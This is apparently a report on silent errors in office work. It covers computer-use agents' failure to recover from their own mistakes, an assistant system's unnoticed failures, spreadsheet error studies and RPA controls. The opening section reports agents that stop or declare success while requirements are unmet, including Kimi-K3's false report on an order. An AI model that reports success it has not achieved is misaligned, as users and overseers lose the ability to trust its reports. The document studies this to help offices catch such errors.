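Users read an agent's closing message first, and sometimes read nothing else. In 10.8% of the failures that Hu and colleagues labelled, the root cause was that the agent stopped, submitted its work or reported success while important requirements were still unmet. Kimi-K3's salad order also ended with a false report, but its root cause occurred 40 steps earlier. A false report is therefore often the result of an earlier error.

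Ordinary programs produce false reports as well. One job in the production system used an AI model to write a weekly review. When the call to the model failed, a backup script collected leftover headings from the notes and sent them out as the review. The script always recorded in a status file that the model had run, regardless of what had happened. The reviews looked plausible enough to pass casual inspection for weeks.

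Even the system's checks reported success falsely. For months, a program looked for the code of 67 automatic checks in the wrong field, found nothing, and ran empty instructions instead, all of which passed. The operator discovered this after deliberately introducing a fault that a new check was meant to catch and seeing the check pass.

The failure that went unnoticed longest, for 60 days, was in a backup. The operating system was blocking both the backup program and the diagnostic tools from accessing an external disk. The tools returned empty output, which the system recorded as normal. An office that relies on a report of "no exceptions found" has the same problem unless the report also includes the number of items the program actually examined.

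### Why agents seldom repair their own errors

An early mistake would matter less if the agent reliably found and fixed it before finishing. Hu and colleagues tested this directly, on a simulated office computer with up to 17 applications for mail, banking, tax, shopping and other purposes:

1. They ran six agents on long tasks for which a program had already worked out the correct value at every stage.
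2. For each failed run, they located the root cause, defined as the earliest action that the agent did not undo and without which it could still have completed the task. Experts repaired any unrelated mistakes before that point.
3. They replayed the run to a point between 0 and 25 steps after the root cause, then handed control back to the agent that had made the error. It received the task and the history, but no warning.
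4. The agent had up to 100 more steps, and three attempts. An AI model judged whether it recognised that something had gone wrong and whether it completed the task.

This produced 2,250 test cases. The table gives each agent's lowest and highest results across the six starting points.

| Agent | Test cases | Recognised a problem | Completed the task in at least one of three attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
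| GPT-5.5 | 69 | 16% to 32% | 19% to 26% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 139 | 19% to 44% | 0% to 8% |
| Kimi-K3 | 175 | 8% to 19% | 7% to 23% |
| EvoCUA-32B | 613 | 22% to 33% | 2% to 6% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 571 | 14% to 26% | 0% to 1% |
| OpenCUA-72B | 683 | 14% to 26% | 0% to 1% |

Agents that were good at ordinary tasks were not necessarily good at noticing their own mistakes. Given three attempts from a clean start, Kimi-K3 completed 66.9% of the shorter tasks from which the study built its workflows, and OpenCUA-72B completed 5.1%. Yet OpenCUA-72B recognised its own errors more often at most of the starting points. The comparison is not entirely fair to Kimi-K3, because each agent faced only its own failures, and a stronger agent's remaining errors may be subtler.

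One obstacle is that the agents kept only their 20 most recent screenshots, so after 20 steps they could no longer see the original mistake, though the wrong value was still in the file. From 20 to 25 steps after the error, the rate at which GPT-5.5 recognised problems rose from 16.2% to 21.0%, but its task completion rate fell from 25.5% to 18.9%. Hu and colleagues suggest that an error's consequences become easier to see as its cause becomes harder to trace. That is plausible, but GPT-5.5 had only 69 test cases spread over six starting points, so one or two cases could account for the change.

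Agents often recognised an error but left the wrong data in place or corrected only some of its consequences. Averaged over the six agents, 15.6% of runs succeeded when the agent recognised the error and 12.2% when it didn't. These figures need some caution, because GPT-5.5 passed more than 30% of individual runs in both groups, which is hard to reconcile with a top success rate of 25.5% when only one of three attempts had to succeed.

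Training helped agents notice errors more than it helped them fix them. Hu and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-35B-A3B on 8,577 examples of successful recovery, which raised its error recognition rate from 19.9% to 35.2% and its rate of full recovery on the same failures from 0.2% to 1.9%. The extra checking step in RITE also helped more with noticing errors than with fixing them. This suggests that in an office, an agent's error detection is most useful if it alerts a person who can fix the problem.

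The study leaves out mistakes that an agent corrected on its own at the first attempt, so it understates how often agents correct themselves. It also tested none of the GPT-6 or Claude Fable models, which may recover better. But the errors it selected are the kind that reach an office's records. In 60% of the runs where the error became explicit, the first clear evidence appeared at the final step, so a person watching would often have seen nothing obviously wrong until then.

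### Faults in the software around the agent

Benchmarks last minutes or hours, and some silent failures last weeks. *When Errors Become Narratives* follows a personal assistant that sends its user messages and digests, and that had been running continuously since March 2026. Between 9 April and 2 June, its operator documented 22 incidents in which something was failing while every automatic indicator showed that all was well. The study sorts them into five classes according to how the error escaped notice:

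| Class | Incidents | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quirks of the operating system or platform | 1 | Malformed text stopped a monitoring script for seven days |
| Design assumptions that did not hold | 4 | A program looked for a file in the wrong places and ran without its filter for five days |
| Errors swallowed or stripped of their cause | 5 | A used-up quota reached the operator only as "HTTP 502" |
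| False content built from errors or unlabelled data | 4 | The invented crisis at Hugging Face |
| Missed operating steps and blind spots in monitoring | 8 | A finished job never ran because nobody had added it to the schedule |

The study classifies only four of the 22 incidents as specific to AI, and in one of those, the weekly review, a plain script produced the false content. Most of the others began in scripts, schedules and settings. For example, one job was missing from the schedule, and a better AI model would not have added it.

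The failures went unnoticed for between 13 hours and 60 days, and a person reading the system's output discovered roughly 70% of them. The automatic checks had prevented no new kind of incident, but they were better at stopping repeats. The operator reviewed the first 15 incidents and found that the checks added afterwards would at least partly block 13 of them from happening again.

All of this comes from one system on one Mac, with one human operator. The operator and an AI assistant, Claude, classified the incidents without an independent check, and Claude also drafted the paper. The 70% may reflect an unusually attentive user. The study could include only failures that somebody eventually found, so errors could go unnoticed for longer than 60 days. Its percentages shouldn't be applied to an accounts department. Its case histories are more useful because they show in detail how an error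 can pass through several working components without setting off an alarm.

### When people trust the result

Some errors go unnoticed because nobody checks. In August 2026, Workiva, which sells financial-reporting software, published a survey of 2,272 finance, risk and sustainability professionals, including 847 top-level executives. *One in Four Executives Say AI Errors Have Reached External Audiences* (Workiva, 2026) reports that 84% of executives were at least somewhat confident in the accuracy of AI output without human review. Yet 26% said that internal audits had detected AI errors that reached external audiences or board members. *Executives trust AI despite errors, Workiva survey finds* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that the audits caught these errors before they got out, but Workiva's announcement says the errors did reach those audiences.

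Accounting Today's *84% of execs trust AI is accurate* breaks the 84% into 45% who were very confident and 39% who were somewhat confident in AI output in an annual report. If all the executives answered both questions, at least 10% must have expressed confidence and also known of an error that got out, because 84% and 26% total 110%. Associations Now's *Tech Tools* (2026) noted that executives were also more likely than practitioners to be "very confident".

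Self-reports like these can show what executives believe and that some companies know of AI errors that got past them, but not how often AI output is wrong. A misspelt name and a misstated profit each count as an error, and the survey covers AI in general, not just agents that operate software. Companies whose executives are confident in unreviewed output may still review it. Workiva also has a commercial interest in the subject, since it sells software for making such reports easier to audit.

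Survey results also depend heavily on how the question is worded. In a survey for IBM of 3,221 executives in Europe and the Middle East, four in five said that an AI-related incident had reached their board or senior leadership in the past year (Nordqvist, 2026, *AI incidents reach senior leaders while governance changes lag, IBM survey finds*). That share is much higher than Workiva's 26%, but it may include incidents that staff found and reported as they should. A company that never discovers its errors could truthfully answer no to both surveys.

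## What does spreadsheet research show about errors and their harm?

Since the 1980s, researchers have measured spreadsheet errors directly by setting people tasks with known answers and by auditing files that companies were using. These studies show how often the work is wrong, which surveys of executives can't do. Spreadsheet work is similar enough to agent work for the research to be useful here. A spreadsheet program calculates whatever formulas people enter, a wrong total looks just like a right one, and people copy that total into budgets, bids and payments.

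The standard measure is the *cell error rate*, the number of wrong cells divided by the number of cells that could be wrong, usually those containing formulas.

### Errors in the laboratory

Raymond Panko's *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today* (2016) has the largest collection of laboratory results. It combined 14 studies in which 967 people, each working alone, built spreadsheets from written descriptions. On average, 3.9% of their cells were wrong. Programmers have similar error rates. In four large collections of software inspections, between 1.9% and 3.7% of lines of code contained an error.

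*Spreadsheet Errors* (Panko, 2000) lists earlier experiments in which people built spreadsheets. Most participants were undergraduates, and most of their spreadsheets had only 25 to 50 cells. About half of the finished spreadsheets contained at least one error. The researchers knew the right answer to each task, so they could count every error, whether the participant had mistyped a number, used the wrong logic in a formula or left something out.

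Omissions can be hard to see. In one study's task, a crew of two needed three eight-hour days to build each of two walls, or 48 hours of labour per wall. Someone who forgets that the crew has two members gets 24 hours, which is also believable. Omissions like this made up 53% of all errors in that study, while slips such as typing mistakes made up 3%. The task's wording seems to have overloaded people's memories, and in another experiment omissions accounted for 31% of errors.

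Panko and a colleague gave the same task to undergraduates, MBA students with little spreadsheet experience and MBA students with at least 250 hours of it, and found no statistically significant differences in error rate. However, the experienced group had only 17 people, and their error rate was 1.1%, half that of the undergraduates, so experience may matter more than such a small test could show.

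No money depended on any of these spreadsheets, so the experiments can't show what the errors would have cost.

### Errors in spreadsheets that organisations were using

In *An auditing protocol for spreadsheet models*, Powell, Baker and Lawson (2008) examined 50 finished spreadsheets that had been in use for some time. The spreadsheets came from the web and from organisations such as a bank, a college and an energy company. The auditors were business and engineering students or recent graduates, with several years' experience of Excel and about ten hours of training. They ran two auditing programs on each file and then read the formulas they had not yet reviewed. They could not ask the people who had built the spreadsheets what a formula was meant to do.

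They counted six kinds of error. Five are errors by any standard: wrong logic, a reference to the wrong cell, a bad copy, a wrong input and a missing factor. The sixth is *hard-coding*, which means typing a number directly into a formula. If someone types a tax rate of 20% into a formula, the result is right until the rate changes.

The auditors found 483 separate errors. People often copy a formula down a column or across a row, so each error affected about ten cells on average. The same audit gives very different percentages depending on what one counts:

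| What is counted | Number | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Spreadsheets with at least one error | 47 of 50 | 94% |
| Wrong cells, including hard-coding | 4,855 of 270,722 formula cells | 1.8% |
| Wrong cells, leaving out hard-coding | 2,744 of 270,722 formula cells | 1.0% |
| Separate errors, each counted once | 483 among 270,722 formula cells | 0.2% |

The first figure is much higher than the others because a spreadsheet counts as having an error whether it contains one bad formula or many. The median file had 1,294 formulas, so even a small chance of error in each one adds up to a large chance of at least one error in the file.

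The cell error rate has the opposite weakness, because one bad file can raise it for the whole sample. A single spreadsheet contained 1,711 of the wrong cells, more than a third of the total, while half of the files with errors had 41 or fewer. A manager can't tell from either rate whether the bottom-line figure is right.

### How many errors changed a result

The audit of 50 files did not measure the effect of the errors on the results. Powell, Lawson and Baker (2007), in *Impact of Errors in Operational Spreadsheets*, did so for 25 other spreadsheets, five each from two consulting companies, a financial firm, a manufacturer and a college. This time they worked with the authors:

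1. The author of each spreadsheet described its purpose and any unusual formulas.
2. Two researchers audited the file independently and pooled their findings.
3. They went through each suspected problem with the author and classed it as an error, a poor practice or no error.
4. They corrected each error and recorded how much the most important affected cell changed.

The researchers raised 381 issues, of which 117 turned out to be errors. Correcting 47 of those errors changed nothing, often because the formula pointed to a wrong cell that happened to contain the same number as the right one. Such an error becomes harmful once somebody updates one of the two cells.

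The other 70 errors changed a result. Twelve affected percentages. Of the remaining 58, 34 changed a figure by $10,000 or more, the largest by $110.5 million. So about three in ten of all confirmed errors changed an amount by at least $10,000. These amounts measure changes in cell values rather than losses. Some of the cells were in parts of the spreadsheet that no longer mattered, and a large change in a forecast causes no loss if nobody acts on it.

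The errors were also unevenly spread. Two of the 25 spreadsheets, both from one organisation, had 66 of the 117 errors. Nine had none, including all five from a small consulting company. Eleven had at least one error that changed a result.

The most important spreadsheets did not get the most care. Among the best was one that scheduled doctors and nurses at a medical practice, where a mistake would have been easy to spot and correct. Powell and colleagues found that spreadsheets used to calculate tax liabilities in the billions at a large financial firm were hard to understand and prone to error. The researchers had asked volunteers for spreadsheets they had written and understood well, so spreadsheets that nobody understands any more may be worse than these.

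### Why the published rates disagree

Panko's best-known figure is that 94% of spreadsheets contain errors. The 2016 version of this figure comes from 85 intensive inspections, most of them by commercial auditing firms. Powell and colleagues also found errors in 94% of the spreadsheets they audited (47 of 50), but the agreement means little because the studies counted different things.

The accounting firm Coopers & Lybrand found that 91% of 23 spreadsheets had results that were off by at least 5%. KPMG reported "major errors" in 91% of 22. The British customs and tax agency counted only errors large enough to require extra tax, and found them in 11% of 273. Its definition is the closest of the three to a consequential error, and its rate is by far the lowest. Panko's average leaves out the agency's result because it includes only later audits, which used better methods.

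In *A critical review of the literature on spreadsheet errors*, Powell, Baker and Lawson (2008) raised a more specific objection to Panko's average cell error rate from field audits, which was 5.2% at the time. Of the 43 spreadsheets used to calculate it, 30 came from one consultancy, whose reviewers had raised "issues" about 6.9% of the distinct formulas in first drafts. Those drafts went through six revisions on average before they were finished. The issues also weren't necessarily errors. In the 25-spreadsheet study, only 117 of 381 issues turned out to be errors. If the same share of the consultancy's issues were errors, the true rate in the drafts would have been about 2%.

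The auditors may also have missed errors. They averaged 3.25 hours on each of the 50 spreadsheets, and *The Detection of Human Spreadsheet Errors by Humans versus Inspection (Auditing) Software* (2010) suggests that this was too short to find the kinds of human error that auditing programs can't detect. They also accepted some suspicious formulas as correct because they couldn't ask whoever wrote them. The 1.8% therefore leaves out an unknown number of real mistakes, and it also includes hard-coded numbers that many people wouldn't call errors.

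Another difference is that Panko counts only the cell where an error starts, while SpreadsheetBench 2 also counts the later cells that use its wrong value. So the 10% of cells that Claude Opus 4.6 got wrong in financial modelling doesn't mean it is two or three times as error-prone as Panko's students.

Differing definitions also explain how professional auditors could tell Panko that only about 5% of spreadsheets had "serious" errors. That figure and the 94% could both be right. Every study that examined spreadsheets directly has found a real problem with errors, but an office can't use any of these percentages to predict its own error rate.

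### Why authors trust their spreadsheets

People who build spreadsheets badly underestimate how likely they are to make errors. Panko (2003), in *Reducing Overconfidence in Spreadsheet Development*, asked 80 students to build a two-year income statement. Thirty-five worked alone and the rest in groups of three. Afterwards, they estimated the chance that their spreadsheet contained an error. Those working alone put it at 18% on average, but 86% of them had made one. The groups estimated 13%, and 27% of them had made one, so their estimates were closer mainly because they made fewer errors. When one class learned how few solo workers had got the task right, well over half of its solo workers raised their hands to say they were among those few.

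These were students, but an earlier experiment with nine highly experienced developers gave a similar result. They made errors in 63% of their spreadsheets, and every developer made at least one. On average, they described themselves as "quite confident" in their work.

Part of the explanation is that people remember the mistakes they catch and don't know about the ones they miss. Panko (2008), in *Thinking is Bad*, calls this error blindness. Correcting a few slips can even make an author more confident. In a ship-handling simulation, skilled officers repeatedly came too close to other vessels and grew more confident in their skill each time they avoided a collision.

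Experience alone doesn't correct overconfidence. Expert bridge players judge their own accuracy well because they see the result of every hand and analyse it. Blackjack dealers see just as many hands but have no reason to study the outcomes, and they judge blackjack no better than lay people. A spreadsheet author who never tests finished work is like the dealer. In a second experiment, Panko told some participants how many earlier students had got the same task wrong. The warning only modestly reduced overconfidence and errors.

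### Why organisations seldom inspect systematically

If authors can't judge their own accuracy, the obvious remedy is for someone else to check. Panko has long recommended *code inspection*, in which a team checks a spreadsheet cell by cell, much as software companies inspect programs. Few organisations adopted it. The Tuck School of Business at Dartmouth, where Powell's group worked, collected about 1,600 responses to a survey of spreadsheet use. The school's *Products & Publications* describes a gap between actual and best practice, both in individual users' skills and in large organisations' policies.

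Caulkins, Morrison and Weidemann (2005), in *Spreadsheet Errors and Decision Making*, asked 45 executives, managers and analysts how they checked spreadsheets for errors. Nearly all (96%) relied on a "gut check", a quick look at whether the bottom line seemed reasonable. In 73% of cases someone other than the author reviewed the spreadsheet, but only 13% used test cases and 7% used auditing tools. The interviewees came through personal contacts and described their own habits, so the percentages are only a rough guide to common practice.

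A gut check catches a total that is wildly wrong, but it can miss other serious errors. In one analyst's model, a formula pointed to a blank cell and left out a large part of the analysis. The resulting error of several million dollars passed several gut checks, and the analyst found it by luck on the night of a presentation to the board.

Offices skip inspection partly because it takes time and money. Software projects spend about a third of their effort on testing, and Panko admits that cell-by-cell inspection is exhausting and that inspectors tend to hate it. An office would have to pay for inspection immediately, while the benefit is avoiding a later mistake. One public manager interviewed by Caulkins and colleagues had resisted an auditor's advice to hire staff to check spreadsheets because there was no budget for it. A government analyst sometimes had only half an hour to produce a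 spreadsheet and couldn't have waited for a review.

Other reasons had little to do with money. Many interviewees had never considered a formal policy. Some in small organisations worried that a policy would suggest they didn't trust their colleagues. People also like spreadsheets because they can finish an analysis without waiting for the IT department, and compulsory inspection would take away some of that freedom.

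At least eight interviewees described important spreadsheets that got less review than usual because the deadline was too close, the contents were too confidential to show to colleagues, or a senior executive had done the analysis alone.

Ten of the 44 interviewees whose answers could be classified used spreadsheets for decisions but were not particularly concerned about errors. They saw a spreadsheet as one input among several, and expected an experienced manager to notice a result that made no sense. Their reasoning may be sound for a rough budget that a committee will discuss for an hour.

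### What 121 public failures have in common

The European Spreadsheet Risks Interest Group has collected press reports of spreadsheet disasters for two decades. Thorne and Collins (2026), in *Anatomy of a Spreadsheet Failure*, classified 121 of them, dating from 1995 to 2026. They used ChatGPT for a first rough grouping and then checked each case by hand. Most of the causes were ordinary. Formula errors accounted for 35 cases, data entry for 19, and mistakes in moving or rearranging data for 17, which makes 71 in all. (The paper's account of which cases it left out doesn't quite add up, but the discrepancy is only two cases.)

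Five of the 71 show how differently such errors can reach the outside world.

In 1995, a tax accountant was estimating the annual dividend of Fidelity's Magellan fund. The fund had a net capital loss of $1.3 billion, but the figure was entered in the spreadsheet without its minus sign. Treating the loss as a gain changed the estimate by $2.6 billion, and the fund had to write to shareholders to withdraw a dividend it had promised. Thorne and Collins don't record who noticed the error. Comparing the spreadsheet with the fund's own accounts, including the sign, would have found it before the fund promised the dividend.

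In 2003, a trader at the power company TransAlta made a cut-and-paste mistake that misaligned its bids for power contracts. The bids were binding, and the company lost $24 million. Here too, it's unclear from the account who discovered the mistake. Checking whether each price was plausible might not have caught it, because each could have been a sensible price for another contract. Someone needed to match every price to its contract in the original list before the bids were submitted.

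In 2012, a JPMorgan model for measuring trading risk divided by a sum where it should have divided by an average. If a rate rises from 4% to 6%, the two-point change is 40% of the average (5%) but only 20% of the sum (10%), so the market looks half as volatile as it is. The bank's inquiry into the "London Whale" trading losses described the faulty model in a January 2013 report, though Thorne and Collins don't say who first spotted the formula. The inquiry also found that staff had approved the model under pressure and ran it by copying and pasting. Working through one small example by hand, like the one above, and comparing it with the spreadsheet's answer would have exposed the error.

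In 2024, Norway's sovereign wealth fund announced that it had lost about $92 million because of one wrong date in the calculation of its benchmark, the reference index set by its mandate. The published account does not identify who found the error. The simplest check would have been for a second person to enter the date from the original document. An independent calculation of the benchmark would also have caught the error, as long as the date didn't come from the same spreadsheet.

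**Sutter County, 2026.** This California county received about $105 million in state education money instead of the roughly $25 million it was due, because a row had shifted in the Excel file used to distribute the funds. The county noticed the overpayment and returned the extra $80 million. If the shift only moved amounts between recipients, the file's grand total would still have been correct, so checking it would not have caught the error. Comparing each recipient's payment with the amount due would have caught it.

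Of the five cases, Sutter County is the only one in which Thorne and Collins name who discovered the error, and it was the recipient. Relying on recipients to catch errors is a poor control. In another case, the cryptocurrency exchange Crypto.com transferred A$10.5 million by mistake, and the error went unnoticed for seven months because nobody had compared the payment with the intended refund.

Some of the other failures involved no wrong numbers. In 12 cases, someone shared a file that contained hidden or embedded data. In the most serious case, in 2022, hidden rows in a British Ministry of Defence spreadsheet exposed the details of about 18,700 Afghan applicants. An agent that emails a workbook instead of a PDF could make the same mistake, and checking the workbook's totals would not catch it.

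The list is a biased sample, as Thorne and Collins acknowledge. It contains only errors that somebody discovered, traced to a spreadsheet and reported in public, so it leaves out unnoticed errors, near misses and most internal corrections. Large public bodies probably appear more often because they have to explain themselves. We therefore can't conclude from the 71 cases that 59% of all spreadsheet errors are of these three kinds, or use the losses to calculate an average cost per error. The cases show that even a sophisticated institution can miss a simple slip, and that the damage depends more on how the number is used than on the type of mistake. Snyder County in Pennsylvania made an ordinary spreadsheet error in 2015, and found about $330,000 of unexpected revenue when it corrected the mistake.

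### How far the comparison with agents goes

Agents will probably repeat much of this history. Their wrong results are plausible too. The agent that ordered nine trophies instead of ten made the same kind of mistake as the student who forgot the second member of the crew. Offices also reuse agents' files, as they do those made by people. Nearly half of the people whom Caulkins and colleagues interviewed had encountered errors inherited from an older spreadsheet, and one large non-profit organisation relied for several years on a faulty worksheet that affected contracts worth about $10 million. An agent asked to update last quarter's workbook will start with any errors already in it. Offices will probably test agents' work just as rarely, since they face the same pressures of time and cost and want agents largely to save time.

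An agent can have a lower error rate than an analyst and still make more errors, because it writes more formulas. Suppose an analyst writes 2,000 formulas a month and gets 1% of them wrong, which makes 20 errors. An agent with a quarter of that error rate that writes 40,000 formulas a month makes 100 errors. The office then has five times as many errors to find, with no additional people to check for them.

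An agent's errors may also repeat across many offices at once. People copy their mistakes within a file, as the average of ten cells per error shows, but two accountants in different offices seldom make the same mistake at the same time. If many offices use the same AI model, and it misreads a common invoice format or misapplies a common accounting rule, they may all get the same wrong entry. Thorne and Collins make a similar point about AI-generated formulas, which may be right or wrong everywhere people reuse them. As with the foreign supplier's misread invoices, the error will go unnoticed until someone checks one of the affected files.

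Entering data twice and comparing the two versions is one of the oldest checks in data processing, but it is weaker when the same model makes both entries. Panko recommends it on the grounds that people's typing errors are mostly random, so the same one is unlikely to occur twice. It would have been a good check on the Norwegian date. A model that misreads a blurred invoice, however, may well misread it the same way again, and the two entries will agree. The second entry needs to come from a person, a different kind of system or a separate record.

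When Powell and colleagues pointed out a bad formula, the person who had written it could usually see at once what was wrong. A trace may show what an agent did, but it doesn't always show why, and the colleague who receives the file may never have understood the calculation.

Human judgement protected many decisions from bad spreadsheets, but it may be missing when an agent does the work. The managers Caulkins and colleagues interviewed could ignore a forecast that contradicted everything else they knew. Spreadsheets that produced bills automatically lacked this protection, so a wrong number went straight to a customer. An agent that posts invoices and prepares the payment file is much more like the billing spreadsheet than the forecast.

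## What did robotic process automation teach about unattended software?

Before computer-use agents existed, many offices used robotic process automation (RPA) software to click through screens overnight with nobody watching. Its users call each script a bot. Companies have had about a decade to learn how bots go wrong and which controls help, though published figures are scarce.

### What a bot does

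A doctor in southern Brazil used to download her patients' breast-scan reports one at a time from a laboratory's website. Schulz, Buchaim and colleagues (2026), in *Performance, Scalability and Maintenance*, describe a bot they built to do it:

1. The bot reads a spreadsheet of patients whose reports are still missing.
2. It logs in to the laboratory's website and searches for a patient by name.
3. It selects exams from 2024 and 2025 whose titles contain words such as "mammography".
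4. It opens each one and searches the text for phrases that mark a letter about an upcoming procedure, which can have a similar title but isn't a report.
5. It saves the report as a PDF and notes it in a history file, so that it won't save the same report twice.
6. It updates the patient's status in the spreadsheet and moves on to the next name.

None of these steps involves judgement. A developer has supplied a selector for every button and box, describing where it sits in the page's code, and a rule for every choice. As long as the selectors and rules fit the page, the bot does the same thing each time, taking about 16 seconds per patient.

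Some bots run at a person's desk while the person watches. An unattended bot runs on a server at scheduled times, much like an agent working through a queue of invoices overnight.

### How bots fail

Bots are fragile when a screen changes. If an update renames the Save button, the bot can't find it and stops, which is inconvenient but obvious. The error is silent if the bot finds something else where it expects the right item. Suppose a bot presses Tab three times to reach the amount box, then types £3,140. If an update puts a discount box in that position, the bot enters a discount of £3,140 instead.

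The Brazilian bot had a similar fault, though no update caused it. The website displays reports in frames, which are pages within the page, and the bot tended to pick the largest frame. Sometimes that frame held something else or hadn't finished loading. Over two rounds, the bot collected all 142 reports it should have, but also saved five documents it shouldn't have. Schulz and colleagues found the cause in the logs and corrected the rule.

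Developers can only write rules for cases they think of. EY's *Five design principles to help build confidence in RPA* mentions an investment bank whose bot emailed trade confirmations to customers at the end of each day. The bank found the bot "dangling", in EY's word, because the email address fields were empty. EY doesn't say how many customers this affected. A test with one blank address could have exposed the problem before launch.

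The faster a bot works, the more bad records it can create from one bad input before anyone notices. If a price list is out of date, a clerk who enters ten orders an hour may get a customer complaint before lunch. A bot could enter a thousand orders at the wrong price before anyone arrives at work.

Some bots log in with a person's account. The Brazilian bot used the doctor's, with her permission, which was reasonable for a short study. If a bot in an accounts department used an employee's login, the ledger's history would show the bot's entries under that employee's name, and nobody could later tell the employee's mistakes from the bot's. The bot would also have all of the employee's permissions, including any right to approve payments.

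A bot's rules can also become outdated. If a tax rate changes and nobody updates the rule, the bot keeps applying the old rate without an error message. Someone who used to do the work by hand might notice, but employees who come to rely on bots may forget how to do the task themselves. The American Accounting Association's *Summary of Paper*, which covers an interview study of RPA's "dark side", lists this loss of process knowledge among the five main problems. Companies also often underestimated maintenance costs.

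### The financial institution whose bots flooded its systems

*Robotic Process Automation to Aid Accounting and Finance Departments* (Otero and Fink, 2020), an article for the IT auditors' association ISACA, describes a failure that may not have been any single bot's fault. A financial institution set several bots to copy transactions from one internal system and display them in another. The bots ran at the same time without coordination and quickly overloaded the systems with transactions and irrelevant information, so the systems could no longer operate normally.

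Otero and Fink took this case second-hand from a piece on RPA governance by Reznik, Cunha and Rodrigues. They don't name the institution or give the date, the number of bots or the number of records. The case can't show how often such cases occur.

The case combines an obvious failure with a potentially silent one. Everyone would have noticed when the systems stopped working. But restarting a system doesn't remove unwanted records, and any report already run from the second system might have included them. If two bots had copied the same payment, for example, the report would have counted it twice. Each bot may have followed its script exactly, so testing the bots one at a time might not have revealed the problem.

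Otero and Fink recommend a centre of excellence, a central team that sets standards for bots and monitors them. Two simpler controls would probably have limited the damage here: a cap on the number of records the bots could write per hour, and a comparison of the two systems' transaction counts after the first few minutes.

### A hospital bot and its exceptions

*Leveraging Machine Learning and Robotic Process Automation* (Stevens, Hartman and colleagues, 2025) gives much fuller figures for a bot at NYU Langone Health, a large American hospital group. The hospital receives colonoscopy reports from outside clinics, often by fax, and many of them recommend a date for the patient's next examination. If nobody enters that date, the patient's record defaults to a ten-year interval, which is too long for some people.

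The hospital automated the job with two programs. A machine-learning model reads the report and extracts the date, and an RPA bot enters it in the patient's record. If the model's confidence is too low, the report goes to a queue for a person to check. Nine rules also make the bot leave the record alone and log an exception, for instance when it can't find the patient, when the dates of the procedure and the document don't match, or when a doctor has already set a follow-up date by hand.

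Staff checked the system's work on 690 reports before it went live in October 2023. The study covers results up to the end of 2024.

| | Validation sample | Live use |
|---|---|---|
| Reports received | 690 | 16,563 |
| Reports passed to the bot | 265 | 5,841 |
| Exceptions logged by the bot | 74 | 1,329 |
| Records updated | 191 | 4,512 |
| Wrong updates | 3 | not reported |

Three of the 191 sampled updates (1.6%) were wrong. The bot had used an older report or overwritten a doctor's change, and the team tightened its checks in response. At the same rate, about 70 of the 4,512 live updates would be wrong. This estimate is rough because three errors are too few for a precise rate, the team had fixed their causes, and new causes could have appeared during 15 months of use.

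The hospital accepted missing some dates to avoid entering wrong ones. The model missed a follow-up date in 130 of the 690 reports, but when the team made it more sensitive, it began to extract incorrect dates. The hospital's choice seems right to me for limiting silent errors, because staff can see that a report in a queue is unfinished, while a wrong date in a patient's record looks like any other date.

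The drawback was a long queue. About 10,700 live reports, roughly 24 a day, never reached the bot. In the validation sample, more than two thirds of such reports contained no follow-up date, so a better model could have shortened the queue only partly.

### Where the 30 to 50% failure rate comes from

Articles about RPA often repeat that 30 to 50% of initial projects fail. The figure comes from EY's *Get ready for robots* (2016), a short guide in which the consultancy wrote that it had "seen as many as 30 to 50%" of them fail. The figure reflects EY's own experience, and the guide gives no number of projects, method or definition of failure. Companies often called EY in after a first attempt had gone wrong, so its consultants probably saw a higher share of failures than was typical.

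The claim became firmer as it spread. *Get ready for robots*, Future of Work Hub's summary of the guide, dropped "as many as" from its opening sentence. When EY announced its article on design principles in November 2019, it attributed the range to "an EY study".

The guide's list of ten common issues best indicates what "fail" meant. The issues include starting with too complex a process, leaving the business case until after the pilot, and forgetting to arrange servers. In one example, three such mistakes extend a job from two to four weeks to 10 to 15 weeks, and EY warns that such delays give senior managers a reason to withdraw support. Even a bot that worked perfectly could disappoint if the staff it relieved drifted into other tasks and the promised savings never appeared.

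So the figure measures how often projects fail, not how often bots get transactions wrong. Suppose a company starts ten RPA projects and abandons four before they go live. Its failure rate is 40%, but those four bots have never posted a wrong invoice. If the other six together post 50,000 invoices a year and get 1% wrong, the company has 500 wrong entries a year, all from projects it counts as successes.

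### A governance framework and what it leaves out

In *Q&A* (Hurst, 2023), accounting researcher Nathan Waddoups said that he and his colleagues had surveyed companies and found that almost none had a framework for developing and managing bots. Some bots produced bad data, and the IT department didn't know about others. *Development of a Framework of Key Internal Control and Governance Principles* (Eulerich, Waddoups and colleagues, 2024) presents a framework developed with a Fortune 500 company. The researchers used design science, which involves building something to solve a practical problem and then evaluating it. The framework has 14 control requirements in four areas: deciding when to use a bot, managing access, managing changes, and IT operations.

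To test the framework, they presented it to 84 professionals at different organisations, including auditors, accountants and academics, and interviewed and surveyed them. The responses suggested that it was useful and would suit many organisations. These opinions don't show that companies using the framework have fewer wrong transactions.

Two of the framework's authors then helped to connect it to general accounting practice. Eulerich, Gruene and Wood (2024), in *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Robotic Process Automation*, wrote for COSO, a joint body of five accounting, finance and auditing associations whose framework for internal control has five components. They assigned each of the 14 requirements to one component:

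| COSO component | Requirements for bots |
|---|---|
| Control environment | Competent developers who follow policy; backup and recovery plans |
| Risk assessment | Checking whether existing software could do the job; identifying bots that affect internal controls; an inventory of unattended bots |
| Control activities | Compliance with IT rules; restricted access to bot code; a formal process for changes; restricted release into live use; standards for servers |
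| Information and communication | Checking whether an existing bot could do the job; password and security policies; a process for handling incidents |
| Monitoring | Logging deviations from the bot's schedule |

Only one of the 14 requirements covers monitoring, and it concerns the bot's schedule. A bot could meet it by starting and finishing on time, even if it posted 400 wrong tax amounts. The COSO paper partly fills this gap with further advice, including regular functional tests and logs detailed enough for an auditor to retrace an unattended bot's actions. But most of the requirements control how people build, change and run bots, so an office has to add its own checks on what the bots produce.

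### The controls in an accounts department

A bot that posts supplier invoices every night needs a named owner, preferably someone in accounts payable who knows what a correct invoice looks like. The owner receives the alerts, decides when the bot's rules have to change, and can switch it off. A developer can see that the script ran, but may not know that the tax rules changed last week. *How Internal Audit Can Help Capture Value in Robotic Process Automation Projects* (Alvero and McCarthy, 2020) lists four common pitfalls, drawn from KPMG, and the first is a lack of ownership and oversight.

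The bot should have its own account, with a name such as "invoice-bot-01" and only the permissions it needs for posting. The ledger's history then shows which entries the bot made and which Maria made. EY adds that people with access to a bot shouldn't be able to carry out conflicting transactions, such as placing an order and approving the payment for it.

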